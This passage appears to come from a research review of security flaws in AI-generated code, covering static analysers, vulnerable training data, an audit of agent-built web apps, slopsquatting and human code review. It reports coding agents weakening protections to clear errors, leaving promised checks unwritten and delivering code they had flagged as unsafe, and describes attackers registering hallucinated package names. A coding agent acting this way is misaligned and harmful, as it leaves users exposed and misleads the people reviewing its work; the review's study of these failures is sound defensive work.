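In all three experiments, code counted as "vetted" if a single tool or judging model found no problem with it. Such checks can be unreliable. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) reviewed 1,080 generated code samples by hand and found that 61% were secure. Semgrep rated 60% secure, but its ratings matched the manual ones on only 65% of samples. CodeQL rated 80% secure and matched on 61%. If these figures cover every sample, labeling all of them secure would have matched the manual ratings as often as CodeQL did.

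This is compatible with the 97.75% accuracy in Improta and colleagues' check. They looked at faults of every kind, but only in code that Semgrep had flagged, so flaws Semgrep missed could not lower the figure.

According to *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), analysers mainly detect weaknesses that are visible in a small stretch of code, and miss most flaws in a program's logic, configuration and authentication. A training set filtered by an analyser should therefore contain fewer outdated hash functions, but may contain nearly as many broken login systems as before.

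Large public code collections get less security checking than the data in these experiments did. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus examined The Stack v2, the successor to the collection that Improta and colleagues used. Its makers had removed near-duplicates and applied general quality filters, and the most heavily filtered version holds about 87 million files.

Jahanshahi and Mockus looked up each file in an archive that covers the history of nearly all public code. If a file had later changed, they searched the description of that change for a CVE number. The filtered collection still held the old, vulnerable versions of 19,944 files whose later versions fixed a CVE. The fixes covered 6,947 different CVEs.

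The study shows that general cleaning can leave thousands of known vulnerabilities in place, even when the fixes are public. Half of all the later changes the study found, including those unrelated to security, were made in June 2020 or earlier, years before the collection came out in 2024. No one had scanned this collection for security flaws, so the study doesn't measure what a good security filter would miss.

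A developer could now replace those 19,944 files fairly easily. But the method works only after somebody has found a vulnerability, fixed it and mentioned its number. If a developer had run the same search before anyone discovered these 6,947 vulnerabilities, it would have flagged none of the files. Other files in the collection presumably contain vulnerabilities that nobody has discovered yet, and Jahanshahi and Mockus acknowledge that people will keep finding new bugs after any clean-up.

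It isn't clear how much the known cases affect what models write. They make up about one file in 4,400, and Jahanshahi and Mockus did not train a model without them to see whether it made a difference. Their search also misses fixes that don't mention a CVE, and it may flag harmless files, because a change that mentions a CVE can touch those too.

### Insecure programs made from sound parts

Even a perfect filter wouldn't prevent every flaw, because some don't lie in any single piece of code. The best evidence on how these flaws arise comes from Deng, Fan and Meng (2026). In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, they audited 200 live web applications, each with at least 90% of its code written by coding agents. They found candidates by looking for traces left by two popular tools, Claude Code and Lovable.

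Deng and colleagues had two AI agents search each application, using two different sets of security instructions, which produced 11,150 reports. After merging duplicates, they used another agent to test whether an attacker could exploit each flaw, and two of the researchers checked the surviving cases by hand. This left 1,186 vulnerabilities. Of the 200 applications, 182 had at least one, and the researchers rated about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities high or critical in severity.

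They then read the code, its comments and its history to work out how each vulnerability had come about. They had no fixed list of causes. Two of them labelled each case in their own words and merged the labels afterwards, which gave eight "failure modes":

| Failure mode | What happens | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden security rules | The code lacks a protection that the request did not mention | 658 (55.5%) |
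| Demo-oriented design | The design includes an unsafe shortcut that is good enough for a demonstration | 174 (14.7%) |
| Incomplete change propagation | The agent protects one part of the program and leaves out others that need the same protection | 110 (9.3%) |
| Function-fix side effects | The agent gets rid of an error by weakening a protection | 100 (8.4%) |
| User-dependent security | Safety depends on a step that the user does not know to take | 72 (6.1%) |
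| Forgotten obligations | The agent leaves a protection for later and never adds it | 50 (4.2%) |
| Hallucination | The code relies on an invented function or security property | 13 (1.1%) |
| Insecure instructions | The instructions ask for something unsafe | 9 (0.8%) |

Vetted training code could probably help most with hidden security rules. In one application, the agent wrote a response from an outside service into a web page without neutralising it, which allowed cross-site scripting. A model trained only on code that neutralises such text might well do so without being prompted to.

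But some hidden rules are specific to one application. Whether a nurse may open a certain patient's record depends on how the clinic works, and a model can't learn that from clean code in other projects. Such flaws are common. The largest group of vulnerabilities in the audit, with 339 cases, was broken access control, which lets people see or do things they shouldn't.

Incomplete change propagation is harder still for a filter to prevent. In one application, the agent wrote a check that rejected any request without a valid key. It applied the check to a new group of requests but not to 11 older handlers, the functions that respond to particular requests. In simplified form, the result looked like this:

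```
app.use("/api/v1", requireKey, newRoutes)    // new requests need a key
app.post("/transcribe", transcribe)          // an older request doesn't
```

Both lines are normal code, since many websites require a key for some requests and not for others. The check works, and the code inside the older handlers may be fine. The program is insecure because the agent never connected the check to those handlers. There would be no reason for a filter to reject either line in a training file, and removing all code like them would mean discarding much of the code written for the web.

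Function-fix side effects come from the way an agent works through a problem. When one agent got an error from Supabase, the service that handled an application's logins, it added a second way to log in, with a fixed username and password written into the code. The application then appeared to work, so the extra login stayed. In a similar case of a forgotten obligation, an agent wrote a login page with a note to add the password check once the database could store passwords. The agent never added the check, so anyone who knew a user's email address could log in as that user.

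Deng and colleagues could not see the models' training data, so the causes they give are informed guesses based on the finished code and its history. The models could have learned to write temporary logins and unfinished checks from public repositories, which contain plenty of both. The audit shows that many of the flaws, such as the unprotected handlers, can arise without bad examples, but it doesn't prove that they did.

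Deng and colleagues derived their categories from the cases, but this did not reveal new classes of flaw. The categories describe how a flaw came about, and all 1,186 flaws fitted familiar headings in the OWASP Top 10. The AI auditors were also working from guides to known vulnerabilities, so they could have missed an unfamiliar kind of flaw, just as a benchmark would.

### The same task, done again

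Deng and colleagues also tested how readily these flaws recur. They chose 70 of the vulnerabilities, covering every failure mode except hallucination, and restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared. They then asked a coding agent for the same feature again, three times in each of eight setups, for a total of 1,680 runs. The setups varied the model, the wording of the request and whether the agent had extra security instructions.

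The original flaw or a similar one came back in 434 runs, or 25.8%. As with SusVibes, that isn't a normal rate of failure, and it leaves out any different flaws that the agent introduced. The comparisons between setups are more useful:

- With a short, plain request and a mid-range version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the flaw came back in 25.7% of runs.
- Asking for code that was ready for production reduced this to 11.0%.
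- Adding a set of security instructions reduced it to 11.9%.
- Giving a detailed technical request raised it to 45.7%. Deng and colleagues think the agent followed the details too literally and used less judgement of its own.
- A weaker version of the model brought the flaw back in 39.5% of runs, and a stronger one in 26.2%.

Changing the request doesn't change what a model learned in training, yet the same weights produced the flaw about four times as often with the detailed request as with the one for production-ready code. In 123 of the 560 combinations of task and setup, three identical runs included both secure and insecure code. So in many cases the model could write secure code but didn't do so consistently. Better training data might make secure code more frequent, but the replay doesn't test that.

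The security instructions also reduced some failures more than others. Incomplete change propagation recurred in four runs out of 30 without the instructions and in one out of 30 with them. Forgotten obligations recurred in six runs out of 21 either way. Function-fix side effects had the highest rate under the plain request, at 13 runs out of 27. These numbers are too small to rank the failure modes with much confidence, but instructions to write secure code seem to help less when an agent has put a task off than when it has applied a protection inconsistently.

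In 90 of the 434 failing runs (20.7%), the agent named the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or recommendation instead of a fix. The same behaviour had also appeared in Kabanov's audit. Cleaner training code is least likely to prevent these failures, since the agent had already identified the problem. In the other 344 failing runs, it's unclear whether the model would have recognised the risk if asked.

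### What filtering can and cannot remove

No public study appears to have pretrained a large model entirely on vetted code. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 papers on how training data affects the quality of generated code. The closest case it describes is a pretraining experiment that removed code that would not compile. The resulting model wrote correct code more often, but insecure code usually compiles, so the experiment provides little evidence about security.

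Without such a study, nobody can say how many of the 2,760 security issues in Improta and colleagues' cleaned model were left over from pretraining. If most were, vetting the whole training process could do much better than their 45%. I would expect a real improvement for flaws like SQL injection and outdated cryptography, where a short piece of code is either safe or unsafe and a tool can usually detect the difference.

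The improvement would probably be smaller for flaws that a filter can't detect in a training file, either because nobody has written a rule for them or because each piece of the code is sound on its own, as with the unprotected handlers.

Filtering also only removes code, so deleting every insecure login page from a collection adds no secure ones. A model trained on few secure examples may have to generate code without a close one to follow. He et al. found 22 papers that link poor output to gaps in the training data, such as too few examples of a recent library or of security cases, and 10 that link insecure output to vulnerable examples. Those counts reflect what researchers chose to study, not the size of the effects.

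## Why do invented packages and functions matter for security?

Language models sometimes write code that refers to a package or function that does not exist. This is usually harmless, because the program stops with an error and somebody fixes it. It becomes a security flaw if an attacker publishes malware under the invented package's name, or if the program keeps running without a protection it appears to have. Both weaknesses existed before language models began causing them, but a reviewer who knows the older versions could still miss the new ones.

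### How an invented name lets an attacker in

Most programs depend on packages, which are bundles of code that other people publish. Python programmers usually get them from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers from one called npm. A command such as `pip install`, followed by a name, downloads whatever package has that name, and installing a package can run its code.

If nobody has registered an invented package name, the install command fails. But anyone with an email address can register one, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads (Churilov, 2026, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*). An attacker can therefore ask a model thousands of programming questions, collect the names it invents, and publish malware under them. When a developer or coding agent later gets the same suggestion and runs the command, it installs the malware instead of failing with an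 error that would have exposed the mistake.

Security researchers call this slopsquatting, after "slop", slang for poor AI output, and "typosquatting", the older trick of registering misspelled names. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). The attacker doesn't need access to the model or the developer's computer. Collecting invented names is also cheap, as Churilov's survey of five models cost about $1,160 in fees.

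The generated code may contain nothing harmful, because the malware is in the package. A reviewer sees only an ordinary line that loads a package with a plausible name.

A registered name can also be the wrong one. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) gives the example of a model that recommends `tabula` for extracting tables from PDF files. PyPI has a package called `tabula`, but it formats text tables. The right package is `tabula-py`. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer and found that half of the names it flagged as hallucinations were already registered, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects.

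### How often models invent packages

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of invented packages in *We Have a Package for You!* (2024; USENIX Security 2025). They had 16 models write 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. Half of the prompts were questions from Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers, and the other half were model-written tasks based on descriptions of popular packages. The team collected package names from install commands and also asked each model which packages were needed. They then checked the names against lists of every package on the Python and JavaScript registries in January 2024.

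Of the 2.23 million packages in the models' output, 19.7% did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the 13 open ones.

To test whether the inventions were random, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same name appeared in all ten reruns for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. The recurring names are the ones useful to an attacker, because the next developer who asks a similar question will probably see them too.

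Those rates are now history. They describe models from 2023 and 2024, most of them small and open, although Churchill (2026), in *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*, was still using the 19.7% figure in the present tense this August. Churilov put the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the names against the live registries in November:

| Model | Share of package mentions that were invented | Share of answers with an invented package |
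|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest figure in the last column partly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts.

The open model, DeepSeek, is no longer far behind the commercial ones. But the commercial rate has hardly moved since 2024, when the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59%. The two studies are only loosely comparable, because Churilov took names from install commands and import statements, while Spracklen and colleagues got many of theirs by asking the models. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, which would lower their rates. Churilov tested models without search tools, so a coding agent that looks names up could have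 a much lower rate.

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave higher rates, of 4.6% to 6.1%, which some news reports still repeat. The rates were higher partly because Python programmers import some packages under a different name from the one they install, and the earlier method counted those correct names as invented.

Small models still invent packages much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that eight models, some with under two billion parameters, invented an average of 24.7% of the Python packages they named.

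All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names. An attacker who registered one of these names could reach users of models from four companies, though four of the names are in parts of npm where outsiders can't publish.

Spracklen and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by retraining. They removed the invented packages from the models' earlier answers and fine-tuned two of the models on the rest. DeepSeek Coder's hallucination rate fell from 16.1% to 2.7%, but its score on standard programming problems also fell, from 51.4% to 25.3%. CodeLlama's hallucination rate fell from 26.3% to 10.3%, and its programming score fell by less than DeepSeek Coder's.

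This is vetting and retraining on a small scale. It reduced the errors without a reviewer having to recognise invented names, because every answer could be checked against a list of registered packages. Most security flaws have no such list. Even for packages, Churilov notes that an attacker who registers an invented name before the check can make it count as valid, so that training reinforces the mistake.

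### Demonstrations and real attacks

Much of the evidence that slopsquatting works comes from researchers. Spracklen and colleagues cite an early test by Lanyado, who published a package under an invented name and found that people downloaded it and built it into other code. In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security registered `react-codeshift`, a name that coding agents kept writing. It combines the names of two real packages, `react-codemod` and `jscodeshift`. Within weeks, 237 repositories on GitHub had downloaded it, according to the Chinese-language news article *幽靈依賴* (張, 2026).

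In July, researchers demonstrated a broader version called HalluSquatting, in which invented names led popular AI assistants to run an attacker's code (Kovacs, 2026, *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*). *Top AI tools such as OpenClaw and Github Copilot can be hijacked* (Cawley, 2026) reports that nine platforms were susceptible.

There is less evidence of real attacks. Churilov found that by November, people had registered 25 (about 1%) of 2,282 names that the five models had invented in April, and at least one had contained malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and researchers and defenders sometimes register such names too. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

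Churilov's project had accidentally left the list of names that all the models invented public since April 30, so attackers could have used it. People registered these names at about the same rate as unpublished ones. This is mildly reassuring, but the groups were so small that the study could only have detected a rise from 1% to about 10% or more.

Churchill describes a near miss at the software company Softjourn. A coding agent recommended a package that it had invented and that an attacker had already registered. The company requires someone to check every package that an AI recommends, and the engineer who checked this one found that it was only a few days old and had almost no downloads. The account is secondhand, but if it's accurate, human review worked because the engineer followed a rule about unfamiliar packages, without having to recognise the malware.

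A much larger attack came in August 2026, when someone published nearly 800 malicious npm packages in 48 hours. Loupia (2026), in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, links them to AI hallucinations because the names were plausible. But plausible names also fool people, so this doesn't establish that the attackers took them from a model. None of the other cases confirms a break-in through an invented name either. Attackers have published malware under at least one such name, but it is unknown how many victims they have reached this way.

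### Encryption that never runs

An invented function can be dangerous even if no attacker registers anything. In their audit of 200 live applications, Deng and colleagues found one that was supposed to encrypt its stored secrets by calling `crypto.createCipherGCM`, a function that does not exist. The name looks right because `crypto` is the encryption module of Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, and GCM is a real encryption method.

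The call therefore failed, and the application's error handling let it carry on storing secrets without effective encryption. A made-up example shows how this can happen:

```
function protect(secret) {
  try {
    return encrypt(secret)    // calls crypto.createCipherGCM and fails
  } catch (error) {
    return secret             // returns the secret unencrypted
  }
}
```

A programmer might add the `catch` part so that a minor error doesn't crash the application, but here it hides the failure. A test that saves a secret and reads it back would pass, because the secret comes back unchanged. To find the problem, someone would have to look at what the program had stored, or know that the function doesn't exist.

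Hallucinations caused only 13 of the audit's 1,186 vulnerabilities (1.1%), but Deng and colleagues think they matter because the code can contain a security mechanism that provides no protection. This is a particular problem for human review because a reviewer with a checklist might notice that a program has no encryption, but here would find a function that seems to provide it.

The 1.1% figure is also a poor guide to how often models invent functions, because the audit covered only finished applications. Most invented functions break the program, so someone corrects them during development, leaving the ones that fail without a visible error. The replay experiment excluded hallucinations because they are hard to reproduce reliably, so it can't show whether better instructions would prevent them.

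### Facts that appear only once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to two stages of training. Its account of the first stage, pretraining, extends a result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024).

Kalai and colleagues use birthdays as their main example. A large collection of text mentions famous people's birthdays many times, but may mention an ordinary person's only once, perhaps in an obituary. Suppose that 20% of the birthday mentions are of people whose birthday appears only once. A statistical rule that goes back to Alan Turing implies that about 20% of the mentions in new text of the same kind will be of people whose birthday was not in the collection. The model can't know those dates or work them out from a pattern, but it has learned to write birthdays as the text does, so it guesses.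 Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a base model, meaning one fresh from pretraining, to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The theorem states this as a lower bound, which holds with at least 99% probability:

```
error rate  ≥  s  −  2/E  −  (35 + 6 ln N)/√N  −  δ
```

Here N is the number of training examples, and s is the share of them whose question appears exactly once with an answer other than "I don't know". E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures the model's miscalibration as the difference between the total probability it gives to the answers it rates as likely and how often those answers occur in the training distribution. With s at 20% and N at 100 million, the two middle terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so the error rate is at least 18% minus δ.

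The result depends on several assumptions:

- Each question has a single correct answer, picked at random and independently of the others, so there is no pattern to learn. The only other acceptable response is "I don't know".
- There is only one way to write each answer.
- The training data contains no false statements, and its questions come up as often as they will in use.
- The model is well calibrated, or δ could cancel out the rest of the bound. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions by simply rescaling its probabilities.

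The result assumes error-free training data, so it implies that even perfectly accurate data would not prevent these mistakes. Kalai and colleagues expect the errors in real data to make the problem worse.

But the theorem only partly fits package names, because they are not random. Many follow conventions, and popular ones appear often in the training data. Kalai and Vempala wrote that pretraining has no statistical reason to cause hallucinations about facts that appear repeatedly, or about systematic facts such as arithmetic. The theorem is therefore more relevant to obscure packages than to popular ones.

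Models often repeat the same invented names, which also suggests a cause other than blind guessing. When Kalai and colleagues asked a model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates, as one would expect from blind guessing. Yet 43% of the invented packages in Spracklen and colleagues' test came back in all ten reruns. Churilov suggests that models learn some wrong names from tutorials that use an informal name for a package, and produce others by extending a naming convention too far. `react-codeshift` and `createCipherGCM` both look like the second kind. No one has tested either explanation directly, but both fit the repetition better than random guessing does.

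Kalai and colleagues also prove a more general theorem that doesn't require facts to be random. Roughly, a base model's error rate is at least twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements if asked to sort valid ones from errors. The theorem could cover package names too, but using it to predict how often models will invent them requires first measuring how well the models can tell real names from false ones.

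### Tests that reward guessing

After pretraining, developers train models further, partly to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses will score at least as well as one that admits uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's changes to real software pass a set of tests.

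The same reasoning applies to invented names in code. If a program fails because a package doesn't exist, the model gets zero, but it would also have got zero for declining to answer. The fake encryption is worse, because a model could get full marks for it if the tests only check that the application works.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it must be to answer, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. If the required confidence is t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At 90%, the model loses nine points, so guessing raises its expected score only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. The paper does not test whether training with such scores would reduce invented packages.

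### What a model can do instead of guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is avoidable, even though the title of Kalai and Vempala's paper says that calibrated models "must" hallucinate. They give the example of a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would not be calibrated in the sense that the theorem requires. The theorem is about base models, and people mostly use models that have had further training.

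*Innovation* (2026) examines the assumptions behind the earlier theorem. One version of its bound becomes meaningless once the training data is large enough compared with the number of possible unseen statements, and removing that limit requires a further assumption. The theorem also assumes that unseen statements are about equally likely to be true, or that their probabilities differ only by a limited factor. That assumption is doubtful for package names, because a name that follows the usual conventions is much more likely to exist than a random string of letters.

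*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a small test in which three older OpenAI models were told to abstain when they lacked evidence. Hallucinations fell to between 0% and 6%, but two of the models also declined to answer 10% of the questions they could have answered.

Models can recognise some of the package names they invent. Three of the four models that Spracklen and colleagues tested could tell real package names from invented ones with more than 75% accuracy. But when the team had two models check their own answers and try again, DeepSeek Coder's hallucination rate fell only from 16.1% to 13.0%, and CodeLlama's barely changed.

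Looking names up works better. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*, the 2026 comparison of eight models, retrieving package information for the models cut the average rate from 24.7% to 11.5%. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes a method that checks names during generation and is intended to bring the rate to zero. Kalai and colleagues caution that models still have an incentive to guess when a search finds nothing. Still, it is unusually easy to check whether a name exists. A coding agent could have discovered that `createCipherGCM` was missing by running one line of code.

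### An old weakness with a new cause

Slopsquatting is a new way to exploit a known weakness, which is that programs install packages based on their names. A registry delivers whatever package has the requested name, and attackers have long taken advantage of this. In typosquatting, they wait for a developer to mistype the name. In dependency confusion, which became widely known in 2021, they publish a package under the same name as one that a company uses privately, and the company's software may fetch the public one by mistake. In slopsquatting, the wrong name comes from a language model. Spracklen and colleagues fairly call it a novel form of this kind of attack.

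A demonstration from August 2026 supports this view, because it worked without any hallucination. The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026) reports that researchers registered an unclaimed package name that existing documentation mentioned. In less than an hour, a Fortune 500 company's coding agent had contacted their server.

The missing encryption is also an old weakness. Programmers have long written error handling that lets a program continue after a security check fails, and MITRE's catalogue lists this as CWE-636, "Not Failing Securely". This case is unusual because the protection could never have worked.

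The new cause still matters to reviewers because it changes where they need to look. Defences against typosquatting often search for names that closely resemble real ones, but only 13% of the invented Python names in Spracklen and colleagues' study were within two characters of a real package name. Knowing about the older attacks did not make this one obvious either. Spracklen and colleagues note that in 2021, when the first widely used code models came out, an assessment rated the risk of models recommending malicious or misspelled packages as low, but did not explicitly cover packages that the models had made up.

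## How well do human reviewers find security flaws, familiar or not?

Human reviewers often miss security flaws, even well-known ones. In two experiments, reviewers weren't told to look for security problems, and between 3% and 65% of them found a given flaw. Telling reviewers to look helps a great deal, but a general warning helped much less with a flaw that has no textbook pattern. People can find a flaw without knowing its type, although none of these experiments tested a flaw that was new to everyone.

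### A famous flaw and a less famous one

In 2013, Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. These included SQL injection, cross-site scripting and cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request to a site where the visitor is logged in. None of the 30 found all seven. More experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate, and those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

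Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, compared a familiar flaw with a less familiar one. They recruited 146 people online, mostly software developers, and asked them, without mentioning security, to review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' vacations. For 80 reviewers, the code pasted an employee's ID into an SQL query. For the other 66, it accepted a number without checking its limits, so a user could gain an unfair advantage by entering a negative one.

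Both flaws come from trusting user input, and checking the input fixes both. The main difference is that SQL injection has a well-known attack pattern that appears in textbooks and even popular jokes.

After the first review, the researchers told all the reviewers that the code contained a vulnerability, but not what kind or where. Those who had missed it could then look again.

| | SQL injection | Unchecked number |
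|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 80 | 66 |
| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it only after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

The share of reviewers who found SQL injection was about three times as high. Braz and colleagues describe it as seven times more likely to be found because they compare odds.

The researchers had also put an ordinary bug in both versions. In the SQL injection group, 49% found it, compared with 56% in the other group, so carelessness doesn't explain the gap.

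The warning helped 13 of the 28 reviewers who had missed the SQL injection (46%), but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number (13%). Many of the reviewers it helped said they had needed a reminder to think about security. Eight of the reviewers who missed the unchecked number thought the ordinary bug was the vulnerability.

Adding reviewers would help, but probably less than if their chances of finding a flaw were independent. If each reviewer had an independent 21% chance of finding the unchecked number, there would be about a 51% chance that at least one of three would find it. The figure for SQL injection would be 96%. But reviewers on the same team often have similar training, so they are likely to miss the same flaws.

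### Telling reviewers to look for security problems

A second experiment tested the effect of instructions given before the review. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 people 160 lines of Java for registering users on a website. The code had two flaws. It protected passwords with MD5, the outdated hashing method, and it logged the user's email address and unencrypted password when a database error occurred.

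The researchers divided the reviewers into four groups. They gave one group no instructions about security and told the other three to look for security problems. Of those three, one also received a general checklist with 22 items, and another received a shorter checklist that covered only points relevant to this code.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
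| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Asking reviewers to look for security problems greatly improved detection and took almost no effort. The checklists added no significant benefit, even though both contained items that pointed to the two flaws. One reviewer with a checklist still approved MD5 and later explained, "I wasn't aware that MD5 was this vulnerable". A checklist can remind reviewers to check the hashing method, but they still have to know which methods are weak.

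These rates may not carry over to ordinary work. Of the 522 people who opened the experiment, 357 did not finish it, so those who finished may have been unusually motivated. The code was also short, with two serious flaws in 160 lines. On the other hand, reviewers at work can ask colleagues and run the program.

Reviewers also seem to give security little attention in ordinary reviews. Braz and colleagues cite a study of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, in which di Biase and colleagues found that only about 1% of review comments concerned possible security flaws.

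### Does spotting a flaw require knowing its type?

Much of the evidence suggests that reviewers match code against patterns they remember. In the 2021 experiment, most reviewers who found the SQL injection said it was common and easy to notice, or that they had seen it before. One who missed it wrote, "I didn't know that this was a vulnerability." Reviewers in the 2022 experiment also credited prior knowledge for finding the use of MD5, which makes sense because the code doesn't look wrong to someone who thinks MD5 is safe.

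But reviewers can also reason from effects, by asking who could reach a piece of data or what an absurd input would do. Some of those who found the unchecked number seem to have done this. They mostly credited general habits, such as checking whatever a user can enter, rather than knowledge of that flaw. Braz and colleagues found something similar for the password in the log. Among reviewers who were told to look for security problems but given no checklist, eight said they noticed the password because the code handled sensitive information, and only one mentioned previous knowledge.

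This kind of reasoning could also catch some of the flaws that coding agents write. A reviewer would have found the 11 unprotected handlers by asking who could send each request, even without a name for the flaw.

This evidence has two limitations. First, reviewers gave their explanations after the researchers had shown them the flaw, and people don't always know how they noticed something. Second, a habit such as "check every input" is a lesson from earlier flaws. It is broad enough to help with new forms of known weaknesses, but it may not help with a flaw unrelated to input.

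Reasoning from effects also requires knowing which effects are possible. A reviewer of the Django password check could ask "who can reach this data?" and conclude that nobody could, without considering that response times might reveal usernames. Before 1998, a reviewer would have had to imagine that a product name could become part of a database command to find the flaw in the shop's search page.

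People can find a security flaw without already knowing its type, since someone had to discover each type first. But those discoverers may have spent weeks on a problem, and a reviewer may have only ten minutes.

People might do more of this reasoning when attacking a running program than when reading code. *Vulnerability Detection is Just the Beginning*, a 2021 research plan, describes a preliminary study in which students compared five ways of finding vulnerabilities in OpenMRS, a medical records system. Exploratory manual penetration testing, in which a person tries attacks without a fixed script, found the most vulnerabilities per hour. However, the students did this at the end of their course, when they knew more about security and OpenMRS. The result also doesn't show whether any of the flaws were unfamiliar to them.

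The experiments by Braz and her colleagues come closest to answering the question, but all four flaws they tested belong to catalogued types. Reviewers were worse at finding a less recognisable flaw, though some still found it. To learn how people handle a new class of flaw, researchers would need to test reviewers on flaws they had demonstrably never met, alongside familiar flaws that are equally hard to see. Without such a test, it is reasonable to expect human review to catch some new forms of known flaws and far fewer new classes, but nobody can quantify either.

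### Do people trust code from a model too much?

Two early studies compared people writing code with and without an AI assistant, and their results conflict. Perry and colleagues found that people with an assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Sandoval and colleagues found little difference in security between the two groups. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) still uses Perry and colleagues' result as a premise.

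Differences in the tasks may explain some of the disagreement, since Sandoval and colleagues studied low-level code, in which programmers handle details such as memory themselves. Both studies used assistants that are now several years out of date. They measured code that people wrote with an assistant's help, and writing code is a different skill from finding flaws in code that an agent has finished.

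More recent studies suggest that people are fairly sceptical of generated code, at least when asked. In *Aware but Unprepared* (2025), 24 of 61 students said they trusted generated code to work, 24 said they distrusted it, and none said they trusted it highly. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) found that vibe coders of all experience levels knew that generated code had limitations, but their ability to deal with these limitations depended on experience.

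Sceptical reviewers don't necessarily read code more closely. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some parts as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each part carried the label for some reviewers and not for others.

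Reviewers looked at labelled code for longer. For one 25-line section, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%. But their eyes moved in jumps of about the same length, which the researchers take to mean that the reviewers read no more thoroughly. Several reviewers nevertheless said they had been more careful with the labelled code. The label also highlighted the code and showed the prompt that had supposedly produced it, so some of the extra attention may have had little to do with distrust.

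The reviewers also looked for different things. Those who trusted AI more expected sound logic and checked style and consistency, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. One game developer said that strange code from a person probably had a reason behind it, but strange code from an AI stood out immediately. That reaction could help reviewers catch unfamiliar flaws if the flaws look strange. Khojah and colleagues put faults in the files but did not measure how many people found them.

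Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, studied how people choose between two fixes for the same vulnerability. Their 93 participants (79 students and 14 professionals) considered four real vulnerabilities in Java programs. For each vulnerability, GPT-4o had written one fix and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written the other. All the fixes had passed the relevant tests, and the researchers had checked them by hand.

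Participants gave security as a reason for 45% of their choices and ease of understanding for 36%. At the end, 86% agreed that readability had influenced them, and 82% agreed that code comments had. The professionals mentioned security in 27% of their explanations, compared with 49% for the students. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals may have taken security for granted because the fixes had passed their tests.

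Preferring readable code is sensible, but language models are good at writing clear code and confident comments whether or not the code is secure. Training a model on reviewers' choices could therefore reward persuasive comments as well as security. The experiment can't show whether readability leads people to accept insecure code, because every fix in it was sound.

After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that a person had written one of the fixes and an AI the other. Participants switched to the other fix 17% of the time when told that an AI had written the one they preferred, and 6% of the time when told that a person had. The students accounted for the whole difference. Professionals switched in two of 28 cases under either label, but that is too few cases to show that they have no such bias.

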